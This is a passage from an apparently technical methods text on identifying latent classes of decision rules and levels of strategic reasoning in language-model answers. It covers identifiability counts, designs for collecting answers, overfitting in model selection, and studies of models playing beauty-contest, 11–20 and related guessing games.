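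A separate error rate for each true preference would add a third parameter. Asking each question twice could not identify all three parameters, because the two kinds of switch between answers are equally likely, which leaves only two independent proportions. Asking each question three times would be enough.

The same equations apply to one person over many blocks and to many people with one block each; only the meaning of p changes. Some people change their preferences between blocks. Birnbaum cites an experiment in which some participants reversed their preferences on all 20 choice problems from one block to another. If their answers were pooled across the two blocks, they would split evenly on every problem, although the participants were perfectly consistent within each block.

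With a language model, the researcher has to provide a reason for the rule to persist across a "block." Repeating the same prompt in separate calls doesn't provide one, because calls share no memory. Calls with the same persona at least share that persona, so the repeated questions in *Answering the persona, not the person* are suitable for this kind of analysis.

Estimating a mixture of rules also requires answers that vary. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller et al., 2026) gave six models the personas of patients from published case reports and had them fill in a standard eating questionnaire. Each condition (a combination of model, patient and prompt) ran about 50 times. For 30 percent of the pairs of item and condition, the score was identical in every run. Such an item can show which answer a persona leads to, but it gives no information about a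 mixture of rules within that persona.

### How many questions a mixture needs

Different questions can substitute for repetitions, and they allow more than two classes. If each subject answers J yes/no items, there are 2^J possible patterns of answers. Their proportions add up to one, so 2^J − 1 of them are free. A model with K unrestricted classes has a separate probability of "yes" for each class and item, plus K − 1 free class shares, for a total of KJ + K − 1 parameters. If there are more parameters than free proportions, the data cannot determine every parameter.

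Song and Hong (2026) encountered this limit in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*. They analyzed a million Korean persona descriptions that NVIDIA had generated with AI, recording whether each one mentioned five ways of using digital content: viewing, reading, listening, gaming, and discovering or sharing. Five items give 31 free proportions. Six classes would need 35 parameters, so Song and Hong ruled that model out in advance. Five classes would need 29, which they considered too close to the limit for a main candidate, and they chose four.

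The largest class, with 73 percent of the personas, mentioned little except occasional viewing. The others centered on viewing (21 percent), reading (4 percent) and listening (2 percent). These classes are patterns in generated text, not decision rules, but the statistical model is the same. The classification was only moderately clear. The average posterior probability that a persona belonged to its assigned class ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 across classes.

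Having enough proportions is necessary but not sufficient. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, cite an example from the statistician Leo Goodman with three classes and four yes/no items. It has 14 parameters and 15 free proportions, so it passes the count. But the distributions that the model can produce fill a space of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of parameter values produce exactly the same data. Allman and colleagues prove that a safe number of items is

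J ≥ 2⌈log₂ K⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

| Yes/no items | Free proportions | Most classes that pass the count | Most classes that the formula guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 127 | 16 | 8 |

The proof divides the items into three groups and treats each group as one question with many possible answers. Five items can be split into groups of two, two and one, which have four, four and two possible answers. A theorem by Joseph Kruskal applies if these numbers, each capped at the number of classes K, add up to at least 2K + 2. With four classes, both sides equal 10, so the condition is met. The formula is slightly conservative. It requires seven items for five classes, but six items split into three pairs also meet the condition, with 12 on each side. Two items can never identify two unrestricted classes,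 however many possible answers each item has.

The guarantee has three limits. It assumes the number of classes is known. It identifies the classes only up to their labels, so "class 1" and "class 2" can be swapped. It is also generic, meaning that it can fail for a negligible fraction of the possible parameter values.

Competing decision rules often predict the same answers. Bayes' rule and representativeness, for example, agree on 19 of the 21 cage problems. Suppose each subject answers every problem once, and the two classes of subjects, one for each rule, have the same probability of choosing A on those 19. The 19 answers then contain no information about which class a subject belongs to. The other two problems are too few to identify two unrestricted classes, and adding more problems on which the rules agree would not help. Decision theories that agree on most ordinary choices would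 create the same difficulty.

#### Rules fixed in advance

A researcher who specifies the rules beforehand has far fewer parameters to estimate. Each class's rule prescribes an answer to every item, so the class needs only an error rate instead of a separate probability for each item. With five items, six known rules and one common error rate, there are six parameters (five shares and the error rate) instead of 35 (five shares and 30 probabilities).

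If the common error rate is known and below one half, the shares are identifiable as long as no two rules prescribe the same answers to every item. Identifying them requires more information if the error rate is unknown. With two rules, two items on which they disagree are enough, because the model is then identical to Birnbaum's, with the second item taking the place of asking the same item a second time. An item on which the rules agree also helps, because any answer other than the prescribed one must be an error.

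So little data is enough only if the assumptions are right. If the researcher leaves out a rule that some subjects use, the analysis assigns those subjects to whichever listed class fits them best, and the estimated error rate rises. If errors are more common on some items than on others, the error rate estimated from the item where the rules agree will be wrong for the item where they disagree. Varying the temperature could provide more information, but only with further assumptions about how temperature affects the choice of rule and the error rate.

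### Three ways to collect the answers

Everything above assumes that the answers are linked. With a language model, the researcher can ask each question in a separate call, ask them all in one conversation, or write one opening and continue it separately for each question. The table applies these three designs to the earlier example and shows how often a repeated question would get a different answer.

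| Design | One rule, 34% errors | 70/30 mixture, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 45% | 45% |
| One conversation | 45%, but lower if the model repeats itself and higher if it alternates | 18%, with the same distortions |
| Separate continuations of a shared opening | 45% | 18% if the opening settles the rule; 45% if it leaves the rule open |

#### Separate calls

When a researcher asks each question in a separate call, with no persona or other text shared between calls, the data give only the proportion of each answer to each question. Pairing the first answer to question 1 with the first answer to question 2 is arbitrary, and the paired answers will be uncorrelated. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), many studies treat a model's responses as a population, but doing so does not link the answers to different questions.

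*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses this limitation in survey research. Its method first scores one question at a time to learn how common each answer is, then trains a second model on real respondents' complete sets of answers to learn which answers go together. The first stage alone could not reproduce standard measures of how consistently a respondent answers related questions.

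Asking each question in a separate call keeps the answers from influencing one another. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had models rate a business proposal on ten criteria, either in ten separate prompts or all together. Most ratings shifted slightly to moderately between the two methods, and GPT-4o's rating of one criterion shifted a lot. The paper recommends separate prompts when it is important to rate the criteria independently.

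#### One conversation

Asking the questions in one conversation links the answers, but it also makes each answer part of the text from which the model generates the next one, which can violate local independence. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes this problem in questionnaires, where a model that starts by choosing 4 on a rating scale tends to choose 4 again on later items with similar wording, even if those items measure something else. The answers then correlate because the items are worded alike, not because of any lasting trait.

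*CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on a 120-item personality test, presenting each item either alone or with the earlier questions and answers still in view. The researchers ran the test three times with different wordings of the answer options. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 12 percent of items when they were presented alone and on 70 percent when it could see this history. The history also changed the models' personality scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash and the smallest Llama model were sensitive to the order of the questions.

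Those models are old, but Haase and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2026 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The severity scores of four of the five models rose by 0.08 to 0.22 points on a 0-to-6 scale over a nine-exchange conversation with a neutral interviewer. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once in 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model. The model answered some of them differently depending on what had come before, more often when the conversation had kept to one topic.

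Copying an earlier answer can produce the same data as following a lasting rule. Suppose a language model has one noisy rule that gives A 66 percent of the time, and on the second asking it copies its first answer with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise answers afresh. It will give A twice in 57 percent of conversations, B twice in 25 percent, and switch in 18 percent. The 70/30 mixture with a persistent preference produces the same percentages, so fitting the true-and-error model would give two classes and a 10 percent error rate for a language model that has one rule and often repeats itself. Filler questions between the two askings reduce this risk in people, who may forget their first answer, but they are a weaker safeguard for a language model, which still has the first answer in its context.

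The opposite pattern, frequent switching, is easier to detect. The true-and-error model does not allow a switching rate above 50 percent, so data like those from Foster's coin-choice experiment would be enough to reject it.

#### Separate continuations of a shared opening

The remaining design starts with one piece of text, such as a model's written solution to a practice problem, and adds a different test question to each of several copies. No answer appears in the prompt for another, so the answers are independent draws once the shared opening is fixed.

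Two studies have used this design to test whether a model can retain information it has not written down. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) has a model host a word-guessing game, for which it is supposed to choose a secret word. After four turns, the conversation is split into branches. In one branch, the model is asked for the word, and in each of the others, it is asked whether the word is a particular candidate that fits the letters so far. A model with a fixed word would confirm that word and reject the other candidates. Four open-weight models, without access to their earlier reasoning text, did this in 2 to 12 percent of games. In a similar task where the model played a patient with a secret illness, they succeeded 2 to 26 percent of the time.

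Baldelli and colleagues also prove that such failures are unavoidable. A model's reply depends only on the text it receives. If that text is compatible with two different words, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are the same whichever word the model supposedly chose, so they cannot be correct for both. When the researchers kept the reasoning text in the conversation, the models were consistent in 82 to 98 percent of the word games but only 16 to 82 percent of the medical ones.

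*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler opening. The user asks the model to think of a number from 1 to 10, and the model's scripted reply says that it has. Each continuation then asks about one number, with 200 trials per number. If the model had a number in mind, the proportions of "yes" across the ten questions would add up to one. For 11 of 17 models they added up to less than 0.05, because the models nearly always answered "no." One version of GPT-4o came close to one, at 1.085, but this was a coincidence, since its total was 2.18 with numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 with numbers from 1 to 20.

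The same reasoning applies to decision rules, although neither study estimated any. If a model opens by writing "I have decided how I will judge these samples", the opening does not settle the rule, and each continuation would draw one afresh. Computing posterior odds in the opening, or comparing the sample with each cage's contents, may settle the rule for all the continuations. The researcher can check by putting the same question to two continuations of each opening. In the running example, a switching rate near 18 percent would indicate that the openings settle the rule, and a rate near 45 percent would mean that they do not.

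The text containing the rule also has to remain in the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues point out that standard chat interfaces discard reasoning text between turns, so a rule that appears only there will be lost. The researcher must either keep the reasoning text or have the model state its approach in the visible reply.

In this design, each opening counts as one simulated subject. Sampling 300 openings and asking five test questions after each gives a panel of 300 subjects and takes 1,800 calls. Sampling 1,500 continuations of a single opening gives only one subject, so it cannot show how common that subject's rule is. The class shares describe the model after it has written an opening of this kind. A model that has just explained its method might use Bayes' rule more often than one that answers directly.

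Answers sampled from the same opening are exactly independent given that opening, but only approximately independent given its class, because a class groups many openings. For example, two openings might both apply Bayes' rule while one contains an arithmetic mistake that affects every continuation. The answers that follow that opening would then be correlated in a way that the class does not explain.

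### Why large samples can produce false classes

Calls to a language model cost little, so a study can easily collect far more data than El-Gamal and Grether did from their 257 students. The extra data makes the estimates more precise, but it also makes the model-selection criteria from the previous section more likely to add classes that correspond to no real rule.

Suppose the two-class model is slightly wrong, perhaps because errors are a little more common on difficult items, and a third class would improve the log-likelihood by an average of 0.01 per subject. With five unrestricted items, the third class adds six parameters, so BIC selects it only if the total gain exceeds 3 log N. With 257 subjects, the gain is about 2.6 and the threshold is about 17, so BIC selects two classes. With 10,000 subjects, the gain is 100 and the threshold is only about 28, so BIC selects three. The gain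 grows in proportion to the sample size, while the threshold grows only with its logarithm, so with enough subjects BIC will favor an extra class whenever it even partly corrects a flaw in the model.

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves that if the assumed form of the classes is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of classes goes to zero as the data grow. According to *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), the main result covers continuous data, and a more general one needs an extra assumption. With a fixed set of yes/no items, the estimated number of classes cannot grow forever, because there are only so many answer patterns to explain, but it can grow until the model is no longer identifiable.

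Song and Hong's million personas came close to that point. Each additional class up to five significantly improved the fit in a likelihood-ratio test (p < 0.001), and Akaike's criterion favored five. BIC favored four because the fifth class raised the log-likelihood by only about 15, and BIC's penalty required a gain of 41. If the gain grew in proportion to the sample, about three million personas would be enough for BIC to favor five. Even the five-class model fails a standard test of fit (chi-squared of 14.0 with two degrees of freedom), and the six-class model is not identifiable, so no usable number of classes would pass.

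Anticipating this, they decided before the analysis not to add a class because of sample size or p-values alone. A new class had to show a new combination of activities. The fifth class mainly split the low-mention class by how often viewing came up, so they rejected it. The four-class model's expected counts for the 32 answer patterns differed from the observed counts by a total of only 675 out of a million, which suggests that rejecting the fifth class lost little. A study of decision rules could similarly require a new class to prescribe a different answer to at least one problem.

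A good fit to the patterns does not show that the classes are real groups. Song and Hong caution that their classes "do not guarantee that discrete groups exist." The four classes also fit some age groups poorly, implying that 11 percent of personas under 30 mention gaming when 18 percent do.

Subjects may also differ by degree instead of falling into classes. In the true-and-error example, each subject has either a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of answering A. These chances could instead vary smoothly between subjects, following a beta distribution (a distribution over values between 0 and 1). If the average and the switching rate stayed the same, asking twice would produce exactly the same table. Asking four times begins to separate the two explanations. With two classes, about 5 percent of subjects (about 15 of 300) would give two As and two Bs, compared with about 10 percent (about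 29 of 300) under the smooth distribution.

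## Levels of reasoning in guessing games

A number between 0 and 100 carries much more information about the rule behind it than a yes/no answer does, so economists have used number-guessing games since the 1990s to estimate how many steps ahead people reason. In the best-known game, the "beauty contest," every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If everyone picked the same number above 0, each player would do better by going lower. The only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to pick 0, but real players usually pick something higher.

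### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

In the level-k model, a level-0 player does not think about the others and picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0, so picks two-thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player best-responds to level 1 by picking 22.2, a level-3 player picks 14.8, and a level-4 player picks 9.9. A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k, which approaches 0 as k grows. These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own number on the average. Each level is a decision rule because it gives a choice for every version of the game. For example, if the target is four-thirds of the average, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 pick 66.7, 88.9 and 100, the highest number allowed.

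The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) relaxes the strong assumption that everyone else is exactly one level lower. A player who takes k steps of reasoning believes that the others take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps, in the proportions of a Poisson distribution whose one parameter, τ, is the average number of steps. Step 0 has a weight of 1, step 1 has τ, step 2 has τ²/2, and so on. With τ = 1.5, a typical estimate for people, a step-2 player gives steps 0 and 1 weights of 1 and 1.5, and so believes that 40 percent of the others are at step 0 and 60 percent at step 1. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks two-thirds of that, about 26.7.

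| Steps of reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k guess | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Cognitive hierarchy guess, τ = 1.5 | 50 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| Share of players, τ = 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 25% | 13% | 5% |

The two models soon make different predictions. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player who takes many steps still expects many opponents to take few, so with τ = 1.5 the guess stays above about 22.3 however many steps the player takes. A guess of 15, which is ordinary level-3 play in the first model, therefore suggests a much higher τ in the cognitive hierarchy model.

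### Six models in one-shot games

Kader and Lee fitted both models to 100 independent responses from each language model in each version of the beauty contest. They used the system prompt to tell the language model to act as a human decision maker, and they stated in the instructions that the other players were human. The baseline had 11 players and a target of two-thirds of the average. The other versions changed the target to one-half or four-thirds, changed the number of players to two or left it unstated, or replaced the average with the median. Before collecting data, Kader and Lee checked that the language models understood the rules and could choose a winning number when told what the others had picked.

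For the level-k model, a guess y contributes the following to the likelihood:

f_0/101 + f_1 h(y − 33.3) + f_2 h(y − 22.2) + f_3 h(y − 14.8) + f_4 h(y − 9.9) + f_∞ h(y − 0).

Here f_k is the class share of level k, f_∞ is the share that plays the equilibrium, and h gives the probability of an error of a given size. In this section, an error is a distance in points, not the probability of a wrong answer. The errors follow a binomial distribution centered on zero, which is roughly a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. Level 0 gives each of the 101 whole numbers the same probability. Without level 0, a single guess of 80 would have a probability close to zero and could make the whole model fit badly. The cognitive hierarchy version has the same form, but τ determines both the shares and the guesses.

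The table gives the estimates of τ for this game and two others, which the following subsections describe. The human data for the 11-player version, where the target is two-thirds of the average, come from 67 subjects in Rosemarie Nagel's original experiments.

| Game | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1-preview | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
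| Two-thirds of the average, 11 players | 2.39 | 0.86 | 2.87 | 4.00 | 2.46 | 4.42 | 0.00 |
| One-half of the average | 0.56 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 2.52 | 1.08 |
| Four-thirds of the average | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Two players | 0.87 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 2.33 | 1.86 | 7.09 | 0.00 |
| Number of players unstated | 0.83 | 0.77 | 1.26 | 2.15 | 2.22 | 3.43 | 3.01 |
| Two-thirds of the median | 1.09 | 0.00 | 2.87 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 4.00 | 2.46 |
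| 16-round guessing game | – | – | 0.69 | 1.94 | 1.51 | 2.84 | 1.78 |
| 11–20 game | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 3.14 |
| 11–20 game, costless version | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 2.45 |

The December 2024 version of the paper tested older models and concluded that most of them reasoned less deeply than people. The 2025 revision replaced three of the six models and concluded that models trained to reason (the last three in the table before the people) are overall more sophisticated than typical human subjects. The level-k shares are consistent with this, since only the reasoning models had substantial shares above level 2 in the beauty contest variants other than the four-thirds version.

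The human comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. An estimate of zero for Nagel's subjects means the best fit is that all of them picked at random, although the usual estimate for people across many games is about 1.5. The human data for the different versions also come from separate experiments of 48 to 1,468 people each, so the swing from 0.00 to 3.01 is partly due to differences between the groups. Comparing the raw guesses does support the conclusion in the baseline game, where four of the six language models tended to pick lower numbers than Nagel's subjects.

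Some of the estimates are also unstable. The 95 percent interval for Claude Sonnet 4 in the baseline game runs from 0.00 to 4.23, around an estimate of 4.00. When the target is two-thirds of the median, the interval for people runs from 0.00 to 2.46, even with 1,468 people. These intervals suggest that the likelihood has two peaks, so that a small change in the data can move the estimate from one to the other.

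A language model can follow a regular rule and still get a τ of zero. Suppose it answered 33 in every call of the four-thirds game, perhaps because it had learned to count down from 50. No level lies near 33 in that game, so the estimator would put every call in the random class. Kader and Lee similarly suggest that the zeros in that row arise because published discussions of the beauty contest mostly concern versions in which the numbers go down.

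Very high estimates of reasoning level can also be misleading. With two players and a target of two-thirds of the average, the lower number always wins, so 0 cannot lose. A language model can therefore choose 0 without reasoning about the other player, yet the estimate of 7.09 for o1-preview implies an average of about seven steps of such reasoning.

Kader and Lee repeated the one-shot games at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.75, in addition to the main setting of 0.5. The higher temperature produced more incoherent answers, which they replaced, and slightly more varied numbers, but the estimated levels hardly changed. They left o1-preview, the model with the highest estimates, out of this check because users could not set its temperature. They also left out the 16-round game, the only one that links several answers from one subject without feedback.

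### Assumptions behind the shares

The estimated class shares depend on assumptions about the positions of the levels and the shape of the errors, because each call supplied only one number and there were no repeated observations to identify the shares. The estimator counts responses around 22 as level 2 because that is where level 2 is assumed to lie. But a language model that had read about earlier experiments and expected people to average 33 would also pick 22, without working through the levels.

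Responses might also gather near a level because of the prompt. Kader and Lee included two worked examples in the baseline instructions to help the language models with the arithmetic. In one, the average is 50, so the target is 33.3, exactly the level-1 guess. In the other, the winning guess is 14, which is less than a point from the level-3 guess. A response that copied either number would look like reasoning at that level.

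The shape of the errors matters most where the levels are close together. Level 3 (14.8) and level 4 (9.9) are about 5 points apart. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, 31 percent of level-3 guesses land closer to level 4, and even a guess of 15 is only 1.7 times as likely to come from a level-3 player as from a level-4 player. In a group split equally between the two levels, the guesses form a single hump around 12.3. This distribution is almost identical to one produced by players who all follow a single rule that gives 12.3, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. Telling the two explanations apart would take more than 10,000 responses.

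Kader and Lee's estimator has no class at 12.3, so it can't test whether the calls aimed there. If every call did, with errors of this size, the estimator would report about half the calls at level 3 and half at level 4. Even if these were the only two levels and the error size were known, the share of each level estimated from 100 responses would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points, more than twice what it would be if each call's level were visible. Smaller errors would solve much of this problem, and language models may have them, since they often repeat the same number many times. With errors of 1 point, the two levels would separate cleanly.

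### Sixteen games in one conversation

The 16-round guessing game of Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) spreads the levels much further apart. Each of the two players has their own target multiplier and range of permitted guesses, and earns more the closer their guess is to their multiplier times the opponent's guess. Suppose a player has a range of 100 to 900 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the opponent has a range of 100 to 500 and a multiplier of 1.5. The midpoint of the opponent's range is 300, so the player's level-1 guess is 0.5 × 300 = 150. A level-1 opponent's target is 1.5 × 500 = 750, but their limit is 500, so the player's level-2 guess is 0.5 × 500 = 250. The level-3 guess is 112.5, the level-4 guess is 187.5, and the level-5 guess is 100, which is the equilibrium. The ranges and multipliers change each round, so each level has its own pattern of 16 guesses.

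Kader and Lee had each language model play all 16 rounds in one conversation. The model could see its earlier answers but got no feedback. They ran 100 conversations per model, each producing a panel of 16 answers. They tested only the four language models that had reliably given correct best responses to a stated guess; the others got these questions wrong almost every time. The estimates ranked similarly to those in the beauty contest, with o1-preview at 2.84, the 88 human subjects at 1.78 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.69. In 12 of the 16 rounds, o1-preview gave more equilibrium answers than people did.

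A panel can show whether a subject stays at one level, but only if the likelihood holds that level fixed. Leaving out the random and equilibrium classes for brevity, a fixed level would give each conversation a likelihood of

f_1 × (product of h_1 over 16 rounds) + f_2 × (product of h_2 over 16 rounds) + …,

where h_k is the probability of that round's guess at level k. Kader and Lee instead use

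the product over 16 rounds of (f_1 h_1 + f_2 h_2 + …).

Their version sums over the levels separately in each round, so the level can change between rounds. This resembles the case in Birnbaum's example where the preference is drawn again each time the question is asked. The shares describe how often a conversation's answers match each level, not the probability that the whole conversation belongs to that level.

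Kader and Lee estimate the shares for each conversation and report the average for each language model. These averages don't show whether a level persists within a conversation. The average shares are 50 percent each if half the conversations stay at level 1 and the other half at level 2, but also if every conversation switches evenly between the two levels. The separate estimates could distinguish these cases, since they would be close to 0 or 100 percent in the first and close to 50 percent in the second. Even if a level does persist, the model might only be imitating its own earlier answers in the conversation.

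The likelihood has two further problems. First, when a low-level rule prescribes the equilibrium guess, Kader and Lee count that guess as equilibrium play. According to their own list of predictions, this happens for level 2 in 5 of the 16 rounds, so a conversation that followed the level-2 rule perfectly would receive an equilibrium share of about 31 percent. Second, the error distribution has separate parameters for each round. Unless the estimation restricts them further, the 16 answers in one conversation cannot determine them all.

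In a separate experiment, 11 copies of the same language model played the beauty contest for 10 rounds, learning the average and the target after each one. When the target was two-thirds of the average, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to 0 by the last round. The models may have done this without reasoning more deeply over time. If every player starts at 33.3 and then always picks two-thirds of the previous average, their guesses reach 0.9 in round 10. Each player takes only one step of reasoning per round, but a level-k model applied to the last round alone would classify the guess as near-equilibrium play.

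### The 11–20 game

In the 11–20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. They receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Level 0 asks for 20, the most a player can get without thinking strategically, so level 1 asks for 19, level 2 for 18, and so on. Since each level has its own whole number, Kader and Lee can count exact matches for levels 0 to 4 instead of using a bell curve. They also add a random class that picks each of the ten numbers equally often.

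The share of calls that choose a number from 11 to 15 determines the estimated size of the random class. If 10 calls in 100 choose one of those five numbers, about 10 more random calls should have chosen one of the other five, so the estimated random share is 20 percent. About 2 of the 100 calls will then have picked 17 by chance, and the estimator counts any further 17s as level 3. This assumes that no call reaches a number below 16 by reasoning.

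People mostly played at levels 2 and 3. Among the language models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking played at those levels as often, while the others rarely went beyond level 1. The τ estimates for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and people are nevertheless far apart, at 1.00 and 3.14. Kader and Lee attribute the model's low value to its answers having more than one peak, which a Poisson distribution cannot reproduce. The estimate for people also does not translate directly into levels, because at τ = 3.14 a player chooses 18 after either two or three steps and reaches 17 only after four.

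A single level per language model cannot describe these results, because the ranking of the subjects changed from game to game and estimates also varied with the cost of undercutting. On the τ estimates, o1-preview was well ahead of people in the baseline beauty contest, somewhat ahead in the 16-round game and well behind in the 11–20 game. Kader and Lee cite evidence that strategic reasoning in people also varies between games. Claude Sonnet 4's estimate rose from 0.00 to 1.64 in the costless version of the 11–20 game, where every number below 20 pays the same 17 shekels before the bonus.

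Part of the human advantage may come from the instructions. Some language models had trouble finding the best response to 11, so Kader and Lee added an example in which a player earns 20 by asking for 20. They note that the instructions are then essentially the same as in another variant of the game, where level 0 is more prominent. People tend to reason less deeply in that variant, but the human data in the comparison come from the original version.

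#### The argument about memorized games

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) ran the 11–20 game 1,000 times with each of eight language models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several Llama models. All but GPT-3.5 mostly chose 19 or 20, whereas the typical choice in Arad and Rubinstein's data from 108 people was 17. GPT-3.5's answers covered the whole range and were more spread out than people's. Every model's distribution of answers differed significantly from the human one.

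Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game because language models were less likely to have memorized it. To check, they asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions for both games. The models succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of attempts for the beauty contest, but almost never for the 11–20 game. Earlier studies had found that language models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. Gao and colleagues suggest that those results may come more from training data than from reasoning.

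The recall test shows that a model has seen the game but doesn't establish that it copies the answers. Kader and Lee's estimates also drop for the four-thirds version, which requires the same reasoning in the opposite direction, and this suggests that familiarity matters. However, o1-preview still had a higher estimate than people in the 16-round game, which is less widely discussed than the beauty contest. Memorization is therefore a better explanation for the models from 2023 and early 2024 in Gao and colleagues' study than for later reasoning models.

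Their study also shows how one can infer the wrong rule from a chosen number. GPT-3.5 often chose 12, 15 or 16, which would correspond to levels 8, 5 and 4. When asked why, it described these as the highest amounts that guaranteed a profit, which is wrong because 20 guarantees more. Claude 3 Opus explained some of its high requests as fairness to the other player. These explanations may not describe what produced the choices, but each corresponds to a rule that doesn't involve levels of reasoning.

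Gao and colleagues changed the models' apparent level of reasoning without changing the game, by showing them three sample answers with reasons. The models' choices clustered around those samples, whether they were 18, 19 and 20 or 11, 12 and 13. This makes the worked examples in Kader and Lee's prompts more of a concern. Adding the demographic details of 143 real people to the prompts did not make the answers more varied or more human-like. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same 108 human choices it was then compared with, along with reasons reconstructed from the original article, statistically matched the human distribution.

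### Games that separate ten depths

A player's level can be inferred from a choice only if different levels choose differently, and in some games they don't. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players dividing a pool of items. If a level-0 player claims certain items, a level-1 player claims all the others, and a level-2 player's best response is to claim the same items as the level-0 player, so the choice can't distinguish level 2 from level 0.

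They require every depth of reasoning up to a chosen maximum to have its own answer, and they built four games that meet this condition. Three are adapted from known games and separate depths 0 to 10. In their version of the 11–20 game, for example, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and earn the largest bonus by going exactly 2 below the opponent, so the answers for successive depths are 70, 68, 66 and so on down to 50. But a player could work out the first step and then continue the pattern without further reasoning about the opponent.

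The fourth game, Ring 11–20, guards against this shortcut. Five players sit in a ring and each chooses a number from 1 to 20. Each earns that number, plus 10 for being exactly 3 below the left neighbor, or plus 3 for being exactly 7 above the right neighbor. Players at levels 0 to 3 choose 20, 17, 14 and 11. If both neighbors choose 11, choosing 8 earns 18, choosing 20 earns 20, and choosing 18 earns 21, so a level 4 player chooses 18. A player who kept subtracting 3 would choose 8, which is not the right choice at any level. The sequence returns to 20 at level 10, so the game can distinguish only levels 0 to 9.

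The condition ensures that levels differ, but the difference may be too small to distinguish a change in level from an error. In the adapted auction, adjacent levels are only one unit apart, so an error of one unit looks like a different depth of reasoning.

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one condition, the prompt described an opponent at a level from 0 to 9, and the correct answer was one level higher. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to infer the level. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models. The last column is for the least noisy choice histories.

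| Game | Opponent described | Past choices available |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the prompt described the opponent, Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest figure in every game. It fell one level short when the target was above level 4, although its individual best-response calculations were correct and the depth of its written reasoning usually matched its choice. The wording of the prompts, rather than a limit on how deeply the model can reason, may explain this shortfall. The prompts describe opponents up to level 3 in words, but from level 4 on they give the number, as in "Your opponent is Level 5." Falling one level short means playing the opponent's own level, so Sonnet 4.6 may have applied the stated number to itself. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that they cannot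 separate the effects of wording and depth.

The other three models adjusted their answers to the described opponent at most depths of reasoning, so it is hard to treat a level as a fixed trait. If a prompt can move the same model from level 1 to level 9, a level-1 answer in an ordinary one-shot game may reflect what the model expects of the other players rather than the limit of its ability. Kader and Lee told their models that the opponents were human, and a guess of 0 in the 11-player beauty contest usually loses against people who pick high numbers. Estimates of what a model can do, which require describing the opponent, can differ widely from estimates of what it does by default, which require leaving the opponent undescribed.

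When a model has to infer the opponent's level, its accuracy is low in some games (last column), but much of this comes from the scoring rather than from a collapse in depth. The opponent's past choices contain random variation, but the answer scored as correct is the best response to an opponent who makes no errors. In the auction, both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. A level-1 opponent in the least noisy histories bids 1 about 67 percent of the time, 2 about 22 percent and 3 about 7 percent. Against that opponent, a bid of 3 earns 8.1 on average and a bid of 2 earns 7.4, but only a bid of 2 counts as correct. When Zhang and Sarkar also accept answers one level off, accuracy in the auction rises from 10–18 percent to 78–90 percent.

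The mismatch is larger in the Nash demand game, where two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower one still earns 80 percent of its value and the higher one earns nothing. A level-1 opponent demands 19 only about 41 percent of the time, and often demands much less. The most profitable reply is 15, which earns 10.5 on average, while 18, the answer scored as correct, earns only 5.9. In the modified 11–20 game, a level-1 opponent makes the expected choice about 96 percent of the time, so the best reply and the scored answer agree, and accuracy was highest in this game.

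## Strategies in repeated games

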